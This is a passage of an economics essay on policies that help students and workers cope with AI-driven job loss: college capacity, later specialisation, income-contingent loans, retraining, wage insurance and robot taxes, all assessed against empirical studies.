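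Removing the limits adds 9 percentage points to graduates' gains but only 0.4 points to output. Smeets and colleagues infer that people without a degree lose out. The 9 points include benefits that removing the limits would have brought even without AI.

When the simulated students can suddenly choose freely, they mostly go into the fields they had always wanted. Avoiding AI is not their main reason, since exposure to it differs little between fields in the model. Medicine, the arts, social science and law grow, while physics and engineering shrink. Law grows even though it is among the most exposed fields.

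Removing the present caps would have a mixed effect on equality. Under the caps, losses fall mainly on graduates who would have earned least anyway. If the caps were removed, these graduates would gain the most and losses would shift towards higher earners, because the caps protect students with high grades from competition. The spread of incomes would still widen, because individual gains and losses would vary more.

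The simulation leaves out the cost of extra places, and every student in it finishes the course. Removing only the caps is the more realistic reform. Danish output is roughly $400 billion a year, so a gain of 0.3 percent would be worth about $1.2 billion a year, and the new places would have to cost less than that for the country to benefit.

Adding college places could also contribute to a cobweb cycle. In the earlier example, limited capacity kept the swings between shortage and glut from growing. Colleges could reduce this risk by expanding only where demand has grown for several years, and by letting students switch programs without losing credits. The Danish model can't be used to test either idea, because it compares the economy before a shock with the economy long afterwards, when nobody has to guess the shock's timing.

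### Choosing an occupation later

Schools can also postpone the choice by teaching general skills for longer before students specialise. This protects students who would otherwise train for a field that does not last, but it delays their first proper wage.

*General Education, Vocational Education, and Labor-Market Outcomes over the Lifecycle* (Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues, 2017) used survey data from 11 countries to compare the employment rates of people with general and vocational education at different ages. Vocational education helped people into work when they were young, but the advantage shrank with age and could become a disadvantage. The pattern was strongest in countries that rely heavily on apprenticeships.

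Comparing age groups helps separate the effect of people's education from that of their ability. If abler people choose general education, they should have an advantage over vocational graduates at every age, so a gap that changes with age suggests something else, such as skills going out of date. But the older people in the survey went to school decades before the younger ones. If vocational schools used to attract weaker students than they do now, their older graduates would do worse even if their skills had lasted.

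The main challenge comes from Finland, where Silliman and Virtanen (2022) compared applicants on either side of the admission cut-offs for vocational and general secondary schools, who should be alike in most other ways. Admission to the vocational track raised annual income, and the gain lasted at least into the mid-thirties. An earlier version of the study estimated the gain at 7 percent at age 31. Applicants who had preferred vocational education gained the most. Vocational students were no more likely to end up in jobs at risk of automation or offshoring.

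A simple comparison of average earnings would have given the opposite answer, favoring the general track. In Silliman and Virtanen's summary for VoxEU, general-track students overtake vocational students in earnings at 27 or 28 and earn €4,000 a year more by 33. Much of that gap probably reflects differences between the students who choose each track.

The two studies' findings conflict less than their conclusions, because the Finnish applicants had not yet reached the ages at which outdated skills should hurt them most. Silliman and Virtanen argue that later losses are unlikely to outweigh the early gains, and discounting strengthens their case. If a vocational course pays $3,000 a year more than the general track for the first 25 years of work and less for the last 20, then at a discount rate of 4 percent the later loss would have to exceed about $9,400 a year for the general track to leave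 the student better off.

That calculation assumes that decline comes late. If AI took over an occupation ten years into a career, the early gains would be much smaller. The Finnish measure of automation risk also predates modern language models, which expose much office and graduate work but little plumbing or carpentry. A 16-year-old who likes practical work therefore has no clear reason to avoid a vocational course. A better policy would be for schools to teach more general skills within vocational courses and make it easier to move on to other training afterwards.

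### Loans that depend on later income

Someone who borrows to train for an occupation that is then automated still owes the money. With an income-based loan, she repays a share of her income above a threshold, and the government writes off whatever remains after a set number of years. Australia introduced such loans in 1989. English students who started a degree in or after August 2023 repay 9 percent of their income above £25,000 for up to 40 years.

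Suppose our student borrows $40,000 for tuition and repays 9 percent of her income above $35,000 for 30 years. If she earns $60,000 as a programmer, she pays $2,250 a year. At a 4 percent discount rate, those payments are worth about $39,000 when she graduates, so she repays almost the whole loan. If demand for programmers collapses the day she graduates and she takes a $40,000 job, she pays $450 a year, which is worth about $8,000, and taxpayers bear the remaining $32,000.

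The loan also helps people who would otherwise avoid a good course because they fear being left with the debt. It does not help with the other $60,000 of the degree's cost in the earlier example, which would be mostly wages the student gave up while studying.

Critics of income-based loans object that borrowers have less reason to earn more when part of each extra dollar goes to the lender. The economist Tim de Silva found in Australian tax records that some borrowers do keep their income just below the repayment threshold, but the effect was too small to outweigh the value of the loans as insurance against low income. He estimated that replacing fixed repayments with a well-designed income-based loan would benefit borrowers as much as a 1.3 percent rise in lifetime consumption, at no extra cost to the government.

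His estimate concerns ordinary ups and downs in pay, but automation could reduce the pay of many graduates at once. The government would then lose money on a large share of its loans in the same few years. It could survive losses that might bankrupt a private lender, but it would be tempted to raise the repayment rate for everyone, including the graduates it had promised to protect.

### Retraining after a job disappears

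Since 1962, the United States has run a large programme for workers displaced by economic change, called Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA). It offered free training and longer unemployment benefits to people who lost their jobs to foreign competition. It could help workers who had entered an occupation too late, or stayed too long, by paying for them to train for another.

Experts considered Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) a failure for most of its history. Leibenluft (2026) recounts in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* that officials approved no applications in the program's first six years. A 2012 evaluation by the research firm Mathematica found that participants had almost caught up with other unemployed workers after four years, but had not made up for the time they spent training. It estimated the net loss to society at $53,802 per participant.

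People who sign up for retraining may differ from those who don't, so comparing the two groups is an unreliable way to measure its effects. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2022) instead compares similar workers whose applications for help went to different investigators. Workers applied in groups, and the Labor Department assigned each application to an investigator. Some investigators approved many more applications than others, so whether workers got help could depend on who handled their case. The study used records on 300,000 people.

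Workers whose applications succeeded earned $50,000 more in total over the next ten years. According to Leibenluft, they gave up about $10,000 in income while training. In the regions that trade had hit hardest, they were also more likely to change industry and to move to places with better jobs. The yearly gain shrank to nothing by the end of the decade, but Leibenluft reports that it faded only in states where the training was short.

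Hyman's method is stronger, and his ten-year period captures gains that a four-year evaluation would miss. It is unclear how well the result applies to AI. A textile worker could retrain for an occupation that imports did not threaten, but an office worker today has to guess which occupations will be safe from AI.

TAA also reached few of the people it was meant for. As many as 2 million Americans lost jobs because of Chinese imports in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006, TAA covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training. Applicants had to show that they had lost their jobs because of trade. Proving that AI caused a job loss would often be harder, since an employer may simply hire fewer people. Leibenluft therefore favours better support for all displaced workers, whatever the cause, with extra help for those a new technology harms most.

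### Retraining people from AI-exposed jobs

More recent evidence comes from programs under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, the main US law that funds retraining. In *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) matched each trainee with a similar person who received only job-search help. Among people from highly AI-exposed occupations, such as cashiers and office clerks, the gain from training rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–24. Most of the gain came from moving into less exposed work.

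The August 2025 version of the study also breaks down the results by the jobs people were training for. Trainees who aimed for AI-intensive occupations gained about $1,040 a quarter, 29 percent less than the average of $1,470 for all trainees from exposed occupations. The two groups overlap and people chose their own courses, so this does not quite show that AI training is worse than general training. But it gives little support to the common advice that workers should protect themselves by moving into AI-intensive work.

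These gains may be larger than retraining would produce for everyone. The main analysis includes only people who had earnings in every quarter observed before and after training, although Hyman, Lahey and colleagues report almost the same result without this restriction. Only 22 percent of the training records listed occupations in full. Caseworkers also decided who could train, and may have picked those most likely to succeed. The largest gains came when employers were very short of staff, so gains might be smaller when AI is reducing hiring.

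Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, reach a much less favourable conclusion about the same law. They examined 23 million periods of participation and scored each person's change in pay and in how routine their work was, on a scale from −1 to 1. The median score was 0.01. After leaving the programme, 45 percent of participants returned to their old industry and 27 percent to their old occupation.

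The studies mostly describe different people. Only about 5 percent of the participants in Jacobs and Canedy's data received training, and the rest got lighter help, such as job-search advice. Jacobs and Canedy also had no comparison group and measured routine work rather than AI exposure. Together, the results suggest that training can help those who get it, but that the American system seldom moves people out of threatened occupations. Apprenticeships had the best results in Jacobs and Canedy's data. That may be partly because employers choose their apprentices, but an apprentice also knows that at least one firm wants the skill.

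Older participants did worse. Many exposed workers may not need public retraining, however. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* scores occupations by how well their workers could cope with losing a job. Of the 34.7 million Americans in the most exposed quarter of jobs, 23.9 million score above the median. The paper identifies 3.3 million workers as both highly exposed and poorly placed to move, a group small enough for the government to offer long courses instead of short ones.

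### Wage insurance

A worker who cannot retrain may have to accept a job that pays less. Wage insurance temporarily makes up part of the difference. Under TAA, people aged 50 or over could skip the training and receive half the gap between their old and new pay for up to two years, with a total limit of $10,000. Someone whose pay fell from $50,000 a year to $40,000 would have received $5,000 a year and reached the limit after two years.

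In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) used the age rule to compare people who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50. Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which could make people work less, so they measured the same difference between the age groups among workers whose TAA applications had failed, and subtracted it.

Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years. This effect faded to zero after four years, but by then they had earned over $18,000 more, not counting the insurance payments. Similar workers just under 50 earned about $68,600 over those four years, so the gain was large. The scheme also paid for itself, because the government collected more tax and paid less in unemployment benefits.

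Hyman, Kovak and Leive found no sign that wage insurance pushed people into jobs with lower pay or slower pay growth. Workers benefited because they returned to work sooner, before a long gap made employers wary. But eligible workers were no more likely to move to a new industry, so the insurance reduced their losses without helping them leave a declining field. In *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories*, Hyman, Kovak and colleagues (2021) used data from Virginia and found that wage insurance and retraining may have similar long-run effects on employment and earnings.

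Two foreign schemes did less well, and the details of their rules seem to have mattered a lot. A Canadian trial paid 75 percent of lost wages but required people to find full-time work within 26 weeks, and it had only modest effects. More than 40 percent of the eligible Americans who found work took longer than that, so a similar deadline would have excluded many of them. Germany required workers to apply before starting the new job, and few took part.

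The American result comes from people close to 50, and a larger scheme could have different effects if subsidised workers took jobs that others would have got. Wage insurance also leaves out the people AI may affect most, such as graduates who trained as programmers and were never hired, because they have no previous wage to insure.

### Whether help encourages risky choices

Any promise to share a student's losses makes a risky course more attractive, by an amount that depends on the size of the promise. The degree in the earlier example costs $100,000 and adds $20,000 a year to pay until the occupation collapses. If the student could count on $10,000 of wage insurance, spread over the two years after a collapse, her break-even automation hazard would rise from 8.2 to about 8.5 percent, which would change few people's plans.

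If the government instead replaced $6,000 of the lost $20,000 every year until retirement, the degree would pay for itself no matter how high the yearly chance of automation, as in the earlier case of partial automation. Taxpayers could then be funding training that nobody could use.

Some encouragement to take risks is useful, though. A student with no savings may avoid a course that pays well on average because she could not cope with the worst outcome. Insurance corrects this, and employers gain a worker they would otherwise have lacked. It should cover enough of the loss that fear does not decide her choice, but not so much that she has no reason to consider the odds.

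Age limits help governments support displaced workers without encouraging young people to enter occupations that may be automated. A 50-year-old chose an occupation about thirty years ago, so help at 50 can hardly have influenced that choice, whereas an 18-year-old who hears that the government will always compensate programmers might well take it into account.

### Taxing robots while older workers cannot switch

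Governments could also slow automation. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022) argue for a temporary tax on robots, based on the difference between people who have already chosen a career and people who have not.

In one model, robots replace routine workers and make non-routine workers more productive. People choose between the two kinds of work before they start their careers and cannot switch later. The government wants to help routine workers, who earn less, but it can see only people's incomes, not their occupations. If it gives generous support to everyone with a low income, some non-routine workers will cut their hours to qualify. A tax on robots narrows the pay gap between the two groups, which makes cutting hours less tempting and lets the government give routine workers more.

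In the working-paper version, the best tax is 5.1 percent in the decade from 2018, 2.2 percent from 2028 and 0.6 percent from 2038. It then drops to zero, once the workers who chose their careers before the plan began have retired. The government also treats future routine workers less generously, to give young people a reason to train for something else.

The tax is too small to delay automation much. If the price of robots falls by 5 percent a year, a 5.1 percent tax delays automation by about one year. For our student, one more year of extra pay eight years from now would be worth about $14,000 today. The tax is mainly meant to redistribute income to people who are stuck.

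The classic case against such a tax is a theorem by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees. It holds that a government should not tax the inputs firms use, because this wastes output, and should redistribute through other taxes instead. Guerreiro and colleagues reply that the theorem requires a government to be able to tax routine and non-routine workers differently even when they earn the same, which real tax systems rarely do.

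A harder problem is that the plan depends on the government's promise to end the tax, which it will want to break. In 2038, a new group of workers will be in routine jobs they chose and cannot leave, and the same argument for helping them will apply. If young people expect the tax to continue, they have less reason to avoid jobs threatened by automation.

The argument also fits AI less well than factory robots, because it relies on machines replacing lower-paid workers. Where AI replaces well-paid programmers or lawyers and helps less experienced workers do more, a tax could protect the higher earners at the expense of workers who need more help. Tax officials would also have to decide what counts as AI, even though the same program may replace one employee and assist another.

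### How the policies compare

Wage insurance is the only policy with strong evidence behind it, and that evidence is limited to workers near 50. Policies that act before people commit to a career or training could prevent more damage, but the evidence for them is weaker.

| Policy | Error it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More places on popular courses | Missing a field that lasts | Weak: one Danish simulation, with small gains in output |
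| Later specialisation | Entering a field that does not last | Mixed: benefits later in life across 11 countries, but a cost into the thirties in Finland |
| Income-based loans | Entering a field that does not last; avoiding a good one from fear of debt | Moderate on protecting borrowers, little on which courses they choose |
| Retraining | Having entered or stayed in a field that declined | Moderate: gains of $50,000 over ten years under TAA, but few people reached |
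| Wage insurance | The same, for those who cannot retrain | Strong near age 50; untested for the young |
| Temporary robot tax | The same, for those who can no longer switch | Theory only |

### What governments are doing in late 2026

The United States let Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) lapse in 2022, and the programme now serves only workers approved before then. The country's main new programme is Workforce Pell, which Congress created in July 2025. Pell Grants help students from poorer families and used to exclude very short courses, but since 1 July 2026 the law has allowed them for job training that lasts 8 to 15 weeks. People who already have a bachelor's degree can also apply, which could help a graduate whose field has stopped hiring.

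Short courses limit how much students lose if the occupation disappears. In a federal experiment in the 2010s, offering grants for short courses raised enrolment by about 15 percentage points and completion by about 9. To qualify for Workforce Pell grants, a programme has to place at least 70 percent of those who complete it in jobs. This rule should exclude the worst courses, but it is based on past placements. A course that placed 80 percent of last year's students could still be preparing this year's students for work that AI will soon do.

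England's Lifelong Learning Entitlement does more to let people postpone a choice. It lets adults up to age 60 borrow up to four years' worth of university tuition, or £38,140 at 2025–26 fees, and repay it according to income. They can use the loans for full courses or, in some subjects, single modules. Under the government's timetable, applications open in September 2026 for courses that start from January 2027. A student who takes a three-year degree would have a year's worth of loans left for retraining.

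Adults may not want to borrow to retrain, however cheap the loan. An English trial of loans for short courses, which began in 2022, attracted only about 100 students when planners had expected about 2,000. The loans also do little to make up for lost wages, which are usually the largest cost of retraining in mid-career.

Singapore pays directly for mid-career training and for part of the wages workers give up to do it. Since May 2024, citizens aged 40 and over have had an extra S$4,000 to spend on approved courses. Since 2025, those who study full-time can also claim half of their previous income, up to S$3,000 a month, for up to two years. A worker on S$6,000 a month who studied for the full two years would receive S$72,000, half of the wages given up. About 555,000 people took state-supported training in 2024, but that figure is weak evidence of how many will leave a job to retrain, because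 it covers all ages and predates the allowance.
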